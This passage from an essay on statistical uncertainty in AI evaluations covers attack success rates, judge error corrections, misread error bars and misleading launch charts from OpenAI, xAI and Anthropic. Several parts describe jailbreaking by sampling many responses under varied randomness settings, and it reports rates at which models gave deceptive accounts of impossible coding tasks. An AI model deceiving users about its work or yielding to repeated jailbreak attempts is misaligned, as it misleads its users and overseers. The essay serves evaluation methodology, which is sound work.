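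The second kind of variation comes from randomness in the model's responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the verdict from a single response matched the verdict from several responses 92.5% of the time. At that rate, the two verdicts would differ on 30 of 400 prompts, while the difference between A and B is eight prompts. Some of those 30 differences would cancel out, and larger models may be more consistent.

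Averaging several responses per prompt reduces this variation, but not the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, taking two responses instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and taking four reduces it by half. No number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. The gains can be larger in a paired comparison. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimated that the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points with separate samples, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

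Testers could also lower the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its responses are. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between prompts. For example, a prompt that works 60% of the time might become one that always works.

A common shortcut is to run the whole test several times and report how much the rate changes. Wang warns that this captures only the variation in responses, because every run uses the same questions. The error bars can be tiny even if a new set of questions would give a quite different rate.

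Training is a third source of variation. A developer who trains a model twice with the same method but different random starting values gets two somewhat different models, so an interval from one test of one model applies only to that model. To show that a new training method makes models safer in general, the developer would have to train several models with the new method and several with the old one, then compare the groups.

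Attackers also differ. When an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last response, the attempts are related, and Kaur argues that the whole series counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A test in which two experts make a thousand attempts each may therefore provide a lot of information about those two people but very little about a third. Testing other attackers would reduce this uncertainty, but more attempts by the same two would not.

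Finally, the test prompts may not resemble those the model will face after release. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. As Kaur acknowledges, most real users are not attackers, so this doesn't show that the tests misrepresent real attacks. But without evidence that test prompts and real attacks are similar, readers can't infer from a narrow interval on the test that the rate in actual use falls within it.

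### Errors made by the judge

All these intervals treat the judge's verdicts as correct. Two numbers describe how often they are. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it lets pass. The measured rate is then, on average,

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The second term represents false alarms, which cause most of the error when attacks rarely succeed. Adding prompts makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't reduce this error, so the rate converges to the wrong value.

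In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an AI judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The responses came from older, freely available models, and some of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. The share of false alarms is probably lower in a test with one attempt per prompt.

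One suggested correction is to multiply an attack success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but ignores the harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also depends on the model, since a safer model produces fewer real successes for the same number of false alarms. A precision measured on one model therefore can't simply be applied to another.

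Testers can avoid this by solving the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge in the invented test wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses and misses 23.6% of harmful ones. The corrected rates would be 0.9% for A and 3.6% for B. The gap would grow from 2 to 2.7 percentage points, and B's rate would be almost four times A's instead of 1.67 times.

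These corrected rates are less precise than they look because the judge's error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the testers estimated the judge's error rates from 600 human labels, half for harmless responses and half for harmful ones, A's corrected interval would run from 0% to about 4.5%, and B's from 0% to about 7.6%. With 40,000 prompts and the same measured rate, A's ordinary interval would shrink to between 2.8% and 3.2%, but the corrected one would still run from 0% to 2.9%. At that point, only more human labels would make the corrected interval much narrower.

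*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. It gives a lower bound by counting only the violations that a program could verify, then adds those flagged by a judge known to flag too many. It also reports the corrected rate alongside these results to show how much the judge's errors matter. This seems sensible when the judge's error rates come from a small sample, because readers can see both the raw figure and the effect of the correction.

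A correction can also make a comparison worse. The method Lee and colleagues use lets testers measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to several models, provided the judge is equally accurate for all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the method when this condition fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, and the 95% interval, from −49 to −19 points, contained only differences in the wrong direction.

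The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified this difference. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is close to zero for a judge that does little better than guessing. Fiedler recommends reporting this divisor for each model and the difference between models. A method that used separate human labels for each model did better. It put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still did not contain the true value.

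Separate labels are safer for attack success rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges' accuracy varied with both the model and the attack, so a judge is unlikely to have the same error rate for every bar on a chart.

When rates are as low as A's and B's, people can also read all 32 flagged responses, which removes the false alarms without a formula. Missed successes are harder to rule out. If people read a random 100 of the 388 responses from A that the judge did not flag and found nothing harmful, up to nine harmful responses could remain among the other 288 at the 95% confidence level, almost as many as the 12 that the judge flagged.

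## How do readers interpret error bars, or their absence?

An error bar looks the same whether it represents a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval, but its length varies enormously. For model A's 3%, the three versions would cover these ranges:

| Error bar | 400 prompts | 1,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation each way | −14.1% to 20.1% | −14.1% to 20.1% |
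| One standard error each way | 2.1% to 3.9% | 2.6% to 3.4% |
| Simple 95% interval | 1.3% to 4.7% | 2.2% to 3.8% |

The standard deviation describes the spread of single results, so it doesn't shrink as prompts are added. It is useless for attack success rates, because each attack either succeeds or fails, and the bar can extend to impossible rates such as −14%. Standard errors and 95% confidence intervals do shrink with more prompts, but the 95% interval is about twice as long as the standard error bar. A chart maker can therefore halve the apparent uncertainty by plotting standard errors, and readers can't tell which was plotted without a label.

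Error bars are often unlabeled. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, reviewed 163 papers from a visualization conference and found 36 that used error bars with averages, 22 of which didn't explain what the bars meant. Fields also differ in what their error bars usually show. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite a review of the journal *Nature Methods* in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and one showed a 95% interval.

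### The overlap rule

Many readers compare two results by checking whether the error bars overlap, and conclude that there is no real difference if they do. For models A and B, these readers would draw opposite conclusions from the same 32 successful attacks, depending on the type of bar. Standard error bars leave a narrow gap, since A's ends at 3.85% and B's begins at 3.91%. The 95% intervals overlap from 2.9% to 4.7%.

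Researchers misread error bars too. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars. The 473 respondents moved the averages until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant (p < 0.05). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

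When two separate samples have equal standard errors, a difference at p = 0.05 leaves a gap of about 0.8 standard errors between standard error bars, but 95% intervals overlap by about 59% of one arm. If the bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16 for standard error bars and 0.006 for 95% intervals. R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012) has code that draws such comparisons for different types of bar. Belia and colleagues found that many respondents did not adequately distinguish the two types, and Correll and Gleicher describe the resulting errors in p-values as orders of magnitude. Researchers who found error bars baffling were probably less likely to accept the invitation to Belia and colleagues' study, so confusion may be more common than it found.

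The overlap rule fails because it compares the difference between the two rates with the sum of the error bars' arms. The standard errors of A and B add up to 1.94 points, but the standard error of the difference is only 1.38 when A and B are tested on separate prompts, because the chance errors in the two rates partly cancel out. If B had failed 26 times instead of 20, its interval would run from 4.1% to 8.9% and still overlap A's, although the p-value for the difference would be about 0.02.

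Journalists use a similar rule for polls. According to Correll and Gleicher, the Associated Press recommends reporting that a candidate is leading only if the lead is more than twice the margin of error. This works well in a poll with two candidates, because whatever one gains by chance, the other loses. Attack success rates on two models are not linked in this way, and they tend to rise and fall together if both models face the same prompts.

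If the standard errors stay as they are in the example, these are the smallest differences that would pass each test:

| | Separate prompts | Same prompts, ten shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Difference is significant | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 95% intervals stop overlapping | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |

Pairing makes the test more sensitive but leaves the separate intervals unchanged, so the overlap rule misses more real differences. The 2-point difference between A and B is significant in the paired analysis, even though B's simple interval includes A's measured rate of 3%. *Confidence intervals in within-subject designs* (2005) describes the same problem in experiments that test the same people under several conditions. Ordinary error bars include the variation between people, which is irrelevant to a change that most of them share. Belia and colleagues also found that many researchers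 didn't appreciate the distinction between paired and independent measurements.

If two correctly calculated 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between the results is significant at the 5% level, however the results are correlated. The difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap. A gap between standard error bars doesn't guarantee significance at that level.

### Values inside the bar

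In 2012, Newman and Scholl reported that when a bar shows an average, people judge values inside the bar as more likely to belong to the data than values equally far from the average but above the bar. This *within-the-bar bias* makes little sense statistically, since the bar extends down to zero only by convention.

Correll and Gleicher tested whether the bias also affects judgments about uncertain estimates, such as polls. They showed 96 online participants 36 charts each, with an average, its margin of error and a red dot for a possible outcome. Some participants saw bar charts with error bars, and the rest saw one of three symmetric designs. Only those who saw bar charts rated dots below the average as significantly more likely than dots above it. In a second experiment, which gave the possible outcome in text, ratings for bar charts with error bars averaged 3.9 out of 7 for values inside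 the bar and 3.1 for values above it.

On a chart of attack success rates, the bias would make models seem more robust than measured. If B's bar ends at 5%, with an error bar from about 3% to 7%, a reader with this bias would find 3% more plausible than 7%. If anything, the reader should favor the higher values, because B's Wilson interval extends further above 5% than below it. On a chart of failed attacks, the bias would instead make B seem less robust than measured. Plotting the rates as dots instead of bars avoids the problem on both charts.

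People also misread the bar itself. *The Paradox of Certainty*, a conference abstract, reports that bar graphs led to the least accurate estimates of an average, often because people took the middle of the bar for the average. Others treat the tip of the bar as the highest value in the data. Reimann's *Perception of means in bar charts* found the first error, called the within-the-bar bias, without the second. Mistaking the tip for the highest value can't do much harm with a simple success rate, but it could with Gray Swan's cheating rates, which average 25 scenarios. A reader might conclude from a bar at 4% that the model cheated in no more than 4% of runs in any scenario. Plotting each scenario as a dot would prevent this, and *The Paradox of Certainty* reports that people estimated averages well from individual data points when the data were normally distributed.

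### Precise averages and unpredictable outcomes

Even a correctly labeled confidence interval can mislead readers about single outcomes. Hofman and colleagues asked online participants to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder further wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a better boulder. Over 1,000 slides, the standard boulder averaged 100 meters and the better one 104. The standard deviation of single slides was 15.3 meters, so the better boulder would win only 57% of the time.

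One group saw 95% confidence intervals, which extended about 1 meter each way. Another saw 95% *prediction intervals*, which cover most single slides and extended 30 meters each way. The first group thought the better boulder would win 86% of the time, and the second group said 67%. The first group was willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder and the second 50, although renting it raised the expected winnings by only 17.5. Text that explained both kinds of interval narrowed the gap in offers to 72 against 54. The main analysis included 1,743 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

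The axis also differed, running from 99 to 105 meters for the confidence intervals and from 70 to 130 for the prediction intervals, so the first group saw a much taller gap. In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues added a chart with confidence intervals on the wider axis. The average offers were 88 with confidence intervals on the original axis, 70 with confidence intervals on the wider axis, and 52 with prediction intervals. The axis thus accounted for about half of the difference in offers, but for much less of the difference in the estimated chance of winning.

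*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which even experts (medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty) significantly overestimated treatment effects when charts showed only the uncertainty of the average. Judgments were more accurate when charts also showed how much individual outcomes varied.

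The same confusion could arise with A and B. If the testers used 40,000 prompts and found the same pattern, the two models would still get the same result on 97% of the prompts, and B would do worse on 2.5% and better on 0.5%. But the 95% intervals would run from 2.8% to 3.2% for A and from 4.8% to 5.2% for B, far enough apart that a reader might assume B nearly always does worse.

How much this matters depends on the reader's decision. Hofman and colleagues studied people who care about their own next result, and acknowledge that policy makers may care more about averages. A company that expects a million attacks also cares more about the average, so the confidence interval is the right one to show. Prediction intervals would not help when each result is a success or a failure. Readers would learn more from a note that the models had the same result on 388 of 400 prompts.

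### Charts without error bars

Most of these experiments compared one display of uncertainty with another, so they can't show what readers lose when a chart has none. Correll and Gleicher's experiment with text came close to testing this. All 48 participants saw a bar chart of a poll result with the margin of error written underneath, and half of them also saw it as an error bar. They had to say whether the candidate would do better or worse in the election than a stated share. The best strategy is to assume the election will match the poll. People followed it in 91.6% of trials with the error bar and 62.2% without it, yet those without it were more confident (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7).

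This may be weaker evidence for error bars than it looks, because the size of the effect is odd. Participants only had to compare the stated share with the top of the bar, which doesn't require an error bar. Correll and Gleicher think the version without error bars was confusing because people had to imagine the numbers on the chart. Both groups also knew the margin of error, so the experiment tested where to put it. The higher confidence is more relevant to AI charts, since it suggests readers largely disregard uncertainty that appears only in a caption.

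*Error bars in bar charts. You probably shouldn't* (2019), a blog post that argues for showing uncertainty without error bars, quotes a more direct result from 2018. Participants guessed the true value from two conflicting GPS measurements. Information about uncertainty improved their guesses, especially when one sensor was much more variable than the other. Readers of AI evaluations face a similar problem when tests differ in size. In Miller's example of the invented models Galleon and Dreadnought, readers of a chart without error bars would have no reason to put more weight on the test with 5,000 questions than on the one with 164.

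There is less evidence about trust and decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that showing both kinds of uncertainty didn't, on average, change people's other impressions of the results. That is mildly reassuring for developers who worry that wide error bars make their work look weak, but every chart in the study showed some uncertainty, so it didn't compare charts with and without it. Participants in the boulder experiments received a flat fee and bid with imaginary money. Correll and Gleicher say that their experiments didn't test decisions with real stakes.

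None of these studies used AI results. The effects could differ for charts of attack success rates, where rates may be close to zero, many models may appear side by side, and readers may already favor one of the companies. Researchers could test this by showing the 3% and 5% chart to safety staff, journalists and customers, with or without error bars, and asking which model they would deploy and how sure they are.

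People who can't define a confidence interval may still respond sensibly to one. In Correll and Gleicher's third experiment, 96 online participants compared two candidates or other alternatives. They picked the one with the higher average in 95.4% of trials, and with every type of chart they were less confident when the statistical evidence was weaker. Experiments do partly support the common objection that error bars only confuse lay readers, since even published researchers misjudge overlapping error bars. Hofman and colleagues also describe a survey in which researchers and graduate students endorsed more than half of a set of false statements about confidence intervals. Fidler and Loftus (2009) nevertheless argue, in *Why Figures with Error Bars Should Replace p Values*, that such figures should replace significance tests in scientific papers.

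Readers can also misinterpret charts without error bars. Those who see only 3% and 5% can't tell whether the rates came from 400 prompts or 40,000, and some will treat both as exact. With error bars, the typical mistake is to dismiss a real difference because the bars overlap. In AI safety, this can be the more dangerous mistake. If B is the successor to A, a developer could point to the overlap and say that safety has not declined, even though the paired interval for the increase excludes zero. On balance, the evidence favors showing uncertainty in a form that doesn't encourage readers to judge differences by whether bars overlap.

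### Other ways to show uncertainty

Correll and Gleicher proposed two replacements for bars with error bars. Their *gradient plot* is a block of color that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out beyond it. Their *violin plot* is a symmetric shape, widest at the most plausible value and narrower at less plausible ones. Both removed the within-the-bar bias. In the experiment with two alternatives, they also reduced unwarranted confidence. When the difference wasn't significant, average confidence was 4.42 out of 7 with bar charts and 4.15 with the other designs.

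That is a small improvement for an unfamiliar chart, and Correll and Gleicher admit that its practical importance is hard to determine. The results also don't favor either design. For A and B, a gradient plot would show two solid blocks that overlap from 2.9% to 4.7%, so readers could apply the overlap rule to it as easily as to error bars.

A *quantile dot plot* shows the possible values as a fixed number of equally likely dots. Readers can count the dots, which is easier than imagining the area under a curve. If a plot of the difference between B and A had 100 dots, about 92 would lie on the side where B is worse, assuming separate prompts, and about 99 with the paired results. Hofman and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which such plots improved people's decisions about catching a bus. This is encouraging, but the task involved repeated practice with familiar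 events, unlike a single look at a safety chart.

Animated charts called *hypothetical outcome plots* show random possible results one at a time. In the second boulder experiment, people who watched 2.5 simulated pairs of slides per second offered 49 Ice Dollars on average, about the same as those who saw prediction intervals. When the better boulder's true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, participants' estimates of it rose by about 10 points with both displays but by only 3 with confidence intervals. An earlier study found that people made more accurate judgments with the animation than with error bars or violin plots. Hofman and colleagues suspect that their own participants did well with static prediction intervals partly because an easy first question steered them away from answers below 50%.

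Animation can also handle paired results, because each frame can show a plausible pair of rates for A and B that takes the shared prompts into account. But viewers see only a sample of the plausible pairs. If A had the higher rate in 8% of frames, about one viewer in five would see no such frame in the first 20, which take eight seconds. Animation also can't be used in a printed system card.

The testers could also keep the error bars but remove the variation that both models share. For each prompt, they would subtract the average of the two models' results and add back the overall average. A's adjusted 95% bar would then run from 2.2% to 3.8% and B's from 4.2% to 5.8%. With two models, these bars stop overlapping exactly when the paired difference becomes significant, so the overlap rule works. But they make each rate look more precise than it is, which would mislead a reader who wants to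 know A's true rate.

The difference plot described earlier avoids this because it shows one interval for the difference. *Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) advises readers to look for error bars that relate directly to the effect of interest and to pay attention to the design of the experiment. The case for the plot rests more on arithmetic than on experiments, since Hofman and colleagues (2020) still listed its effect on readers as a question for future research. The plot can also encourage people to check only whether the interval includes zero, and so to treat an interval from 0.3 to 3.7 points like one from 1.9 to 2.1. The chart should therefore print the values at both ends.

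## Which published AI charts have misled readers?

The experiments described so far mostly used invented data, such as boulder contests and bird populations. Real AI charts have misled people too, often for simpler reasons than the choice of axis. Some had bars that didn't match their labels. Others put scores from different kinds of test side by side, or ranked models whose scores were too close to tell apart.

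### OpenAI's GPT-5 charts

OpenAI introduced its model GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025, and two of the bar charts it showed were plainly wrong.

The first chart gave results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, described it the same day. GPT-5's bar had one segment for its score of 52.8% without "thinking" (extended reasoning before it answers) and a second that brought the total to 74.9% with thinking. The bars for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were labeled 69.1% and 30.8%. FlowingData, a data visualization website, pointed out that these two bars were the same height and that the 52.8% segment was taller than the 69.1% bar.

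The chart labeled the scores correctly but drew bars at the wrong heights. GPT-5 led o3 by 5.8 points, but if the two older models' bars were both drawn at the correct height for 30.8%, the lead looked like 44.1 points, more than seven times as large. GPT-5 without thinking also appeared to beat o3, though it scored 16.3 points lower.

The second chart showed how often models gave deceptive responses, which OpenAI defines as responses that misrepresent what the model did or how it reasoned. For one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks they couldn't complete, for example because they lacked network access. The labels gave deception rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, o3's bar was roughly three times as tall.

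OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the bars were about right and only the label was wrong. Viewers could have checked this at launch, because OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out the same day and lists the rates as 0.17 and 0.47.

| Chart | Labels | Bar heights | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Right | Wrong | o3 is no better than GPT-4o |
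| Deception | Wrong for GPT-5 | About right | GPT-5 deceives slightly more often than o3 |

The coding chart would have misled people who only glanced at the bars, and the deception chart would have misled people who read the numbers. The coding chart is probably more harmful, because correct labels don't fully protect readers. In experiments by Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, people who had just typed in the values of a truncated chart still overrated the difference.

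OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the charts a "mega chart screwup". Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes a Reddit comment in which Altman said that one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars, and another had wrong numbers. He blamed human error by tired people who had worked late. OpenAI corrected the charts in its launch post, and Kellogg's post from the same day mentions a correction to the coding chart. But PC Gamer found that the original video, with the wrong charts, was still on YouTube several days later.

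Some news reports about the charts then made other mistakes. Tech.co wrote that the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was, but the wrong label made it look much worse. Futurism's *Off the Charts* accused OpenAI of presenting GPT-5's score of 52.8% as better than o3's higher score. But 52.8% was only the lower segment of GPT-5's bar, and its full score was higher than o3's.

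Even the corrected deception chart needs context, because OpenAI had deliberately made the coding tasks impossible. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), also reports deception rates for conversations that resemble real use, which were 4.8% of responses for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5. A viewer who took the chart's 47.4% as the rate at which o3 deceived ordinary users would have overestimated it about tenfold.

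The corrected gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The system card's table doesn't list the number of coding tasks, but if each model attempted 50, the 95% interval for the 30.9-point difference would be about 14 to 48 points.

### A lead of two tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) described GPT‑5's 74.9% score in the corrected coding chart as state of the art. Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, so the claim depended on a lead of 0.4 points.

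The two companies may not have used the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but OpenAI says it used a fixed subset of 477 that it had validated on its own infrastructure. PC Gamer reports that some observers wondered whether OpenAI had left out a few inconvenient tasks. The published figures don't show why the other 23 tasks are missing, but they do limit how much those tasks could have changed OpenAI's score.

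A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 solved tasks. No whole number of tasks gives exactly 74.9%, so the figure is probably an average over several runs. GPT-5's score on the full test would be 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. It would have to solve at least 16 of them to stay ahead of 74.5%. At its usual success rate it would solve about 17, so the lead could disappear if the missing tasks were only slightly harder than the rest.

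The lead is also far too small to rule out chance. If Anthropic used all 500 tasks and each score comes from a single run, the standard errors are 2.0 points for GPT-5 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.1 to 5.9 points. A paired comparison would narrow the interval but couldn't make a lead this small significant. On 477 shared tasks, 0.4 points is a net difference of about two tasks. Even if the models had differed on only two tasks and GPT-5 had solved both, chance alone would produce a split that uneven half the time.

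GPT-5's lead over o3 is more convincing than its lead over Opus 4.1. OpenAI tested GPT-5 and o3 on the same 477 tasks, and even if we ignore that pairing, the interval for the 5.8-point difference runs from 0.1 to 11.5 points. A fair summary is that GPT-5 improved on o3 and was about level with Opus 4.1. A truncated axis could easily hide how close GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were. If the chart started at 74%, GPT-5's bar would be 80% taller than Opus 4.1's, a lie factor of 149.

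The system card also does the opposite, making a potentially important difference easy to miss. For jailbreaks that asked about non-violent crime, OpenAI lists the share of responses that were not unsafe, which was 99.5% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 98.5% for o3. OpenAI describes the two models as generally on par, but the attack success rates were 0.5% and 1.5%, so attacks succeeded three times as often against o3.

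Whether "on par" is a good description depends on the number of prompts, which the table doesn't list. With separate samples, the difference would become statistically significant at about 760 prompts per model. The description is reasonable if OpenAI used 400, but it undersold its own model if it used several thousand. The older model also had the higher rate in the three other jailbreak categories, so the difference is a little less likely to be due to chance.

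### Grok 3 and the best of 64 answers

A chart can also mislead when every label and height is correct. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, and names the method as "cons@64" ("consensus at 64"). The model answers each problem 64 times, and only its most common answer counts.

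Voting can raise a score a lot, because the right answer only has to be the most common one, not a majority. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. Among 64 answers, the right one will appear about 26 times and each wrong one at most about three times, so the vote will almost always succeed. Voting lowers the score on problems where one mistake is more common than the right answer. It also differs from counting a success whenever any of 64 attempts works, because the right answer must also win the vote.

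According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI had set its voting scores against a score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high that was based on single answers:

| Model | Single answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in the comparison |

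Both Grok models beat o3-mini-high when voting is used only for them, but lose to it when all three are scored on single answers. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models, because it adds 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's. These figures don't show which model would win if voting were used for all three.

xAI did publish the single-answer scores, and it named the voting method in its post. But the charts themselves weren't clear to every reader. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked what the shaded regions of the bars represented. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary, reported that the Grok models beat o3-mini on several tests, and could add only that they had used "a large but unspecified amount of computation".

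Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's own approach. OpenAI had mixed the two kinds of score in an earlier comparison, but Data Phoenix points out that it gave the benefit of voting to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini-high could win with single answers. A win is more convincing when the losing model had the benefit of voting than when the winning model did.

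Others in the dispute argued that even single-answer scores aren't fair unless the models use similar amounts of computing power. This objection is reasonable, since one model may write a much longer chain of reasoning for its single answer than another. Lambert also noted that readers didn't know how much the computation behind each bar cost. Printing the cost next to each score would help, but it wouldn't make a score from one answer comparable to a score from 64.

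xAI's livestream chart also drew a complaint for leaving out OpenAI's o3. *Go Grok Yourself*, a collection of reactions to the launch, quotes a user who noticed the omission and added o3's scores, which Lambert writes were clearly higher than Grok 3's. OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it, so a chart could reasonably omit it if the title made clear that only available models were included.

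The small number of problems weakens both sides' rankings. The competition normally consists of two exams with 15 problems each, so I assume the scores are out of 30, which fits 93.3% (28 of 30). The Wilson interval for that score runs from 79% to 98%, which includes o3-mini-high's 86.6%. The critics' preferred comparison, 86.6% against 77.3%, is a gap of about three problems. If those two scores are treated as separate samples of 30, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to 29 percentage points. Repeated runs could show quite precisely which model does better on these 30 problems, but not which is better at competition mathematics in general.

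### Anthropic's replacement chart for Sonnet 5

Anthropic's 2026 launch post, *Claude Sonnet 5*, included a chart of performance against cost on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic then replaced the chart because, according to a changelog note dated June 30, the original used data from a simpler method than the company's standard one and so underestimated Sonnet 5.

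The new chart follows the method in the model's system card. Under that method, the model can use up to 10 million tokens, shorten its record of earlier steps when the record gets too long ("compaction"), and write code that operates its search tools. Anthropic also changed the text around the chart to describe Sonnet 5 as more cost-efficient at medium effort and able to match the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 on some tasks at higher effort.

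In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Schmalbach writes that Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's first chart. The Decoder's July 1 update to *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) describes the two models as roughly level in the corrected data.

The cost axis also changed. According to Schmalbach, it ended at around $10 on the old chart and ends at $50 on the new one. If both axes were linear, a $5 gap would fill half of the old axis but only a tenth of the new one. But the new method is a good reason for a wider range. At Sonnet 5's prices, 10 million tokens cost $20 if the model only reads them and $100 if it writes them all, so some searches could easily cost more than $10.

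Schmalbach accepts that the new method may be better but objects to how Anthropic made the change, and suggests that it should have published both charts, both datasets and a precise list of the differences. This is a sensible standard. Anthropic did date and explain the correction, which is much better than replacing the chart without notice. But the old chart is gone from the post, so readers can't see how much of Sonnet 5's improvement came from the new method.

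Readers also can't tell from the changelog exactly what was wrong with the first comparison. The chart was unfair to Sonnet 5 if Anthropic had tested only that model with the simpler method. If it had tested Opus 4.8 the same way, the comparison was fair, and it was useful to customers with a simple setup because it showed that Sonnet 5 falls behind when it has fewer tools.

News coverage of the launch also included a ranking that the data can't support. Search Engine Journal lists BrowseComp scores of 84.7% for Sonnet 5, 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 76.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, and describes Sonnet 5 as ahead of both on a number of tests. It gives no sample size. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and if each company used all of them once, these are the results for separate samples:

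| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 | 0.3 points | −2.5 to 3.1 points |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5 points | 5.4 to 11.6 points |

The improvement over Sonnet 4.6 is clear. The lead over GPT-5.5 is about four questions, which would not be significant even if the models differed on no others (p = 0.125). OpenAI and Anthropic may also have given their models different tools and token budgets. The replacement of Anthropic's chart suggests that these choices can matter far more than 0.3 points.

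### Attack success rates that count different things

Unequal conditions are also a problem in safety research. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new jailbreak method had an attack success rate of 89% on the model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established method.

The chart's "success" was based on one response per request for the old method and roughly the best of 392 for the new one. The old method modified each harmful request and got a single response from the model. The new method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control the randomness of the responses, using 49 combinations of settings with eight responses each. A scoring model picked the most promising of these responses, and a judge then decided whether it was harmful.

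If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 0.56% per response would produce the reported 89% over 392 independent attempts. For the invented models, a chart that showed A's rate after ten attempts (26%) beside B's rate after one (5%) would make A look about five times as vulnerable as B, although A is more robust.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with 100 requests to find out how much the settings mattered. They collected 49 responses per request for each combination of settings. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20% for nearly all combinations, except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

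These results are compatible because randomness spreads the successes across more requests. The chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average hardly changed, but 49 attempts were often enough to get a success even when the chance was small. The new method's advantage therefore came largely from combining random settings with many attempts. A fairer test would have given the old method 392 attempts too, which was feasible because it produces 500 versions of each request as it runs.

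The Llama 2 7B result described earlier, in which 83% of unaltered requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries, casts doubt on a group of comparisons. The study that supplied those 160 requests had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request. Its best method reached 88%, plus or minus 4 points, on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Many sophisticated attacks thus did worse than repeating the unaltered request. The judges weren't identical, which may partly account for the 5-point gap to the best method but is unlikely to explain the gap to the others. A chart of new attacks should include a bar for plain repetition with the same number of attempts, because the usual baseline of one attempt per unaltered request is much too easy to beat.

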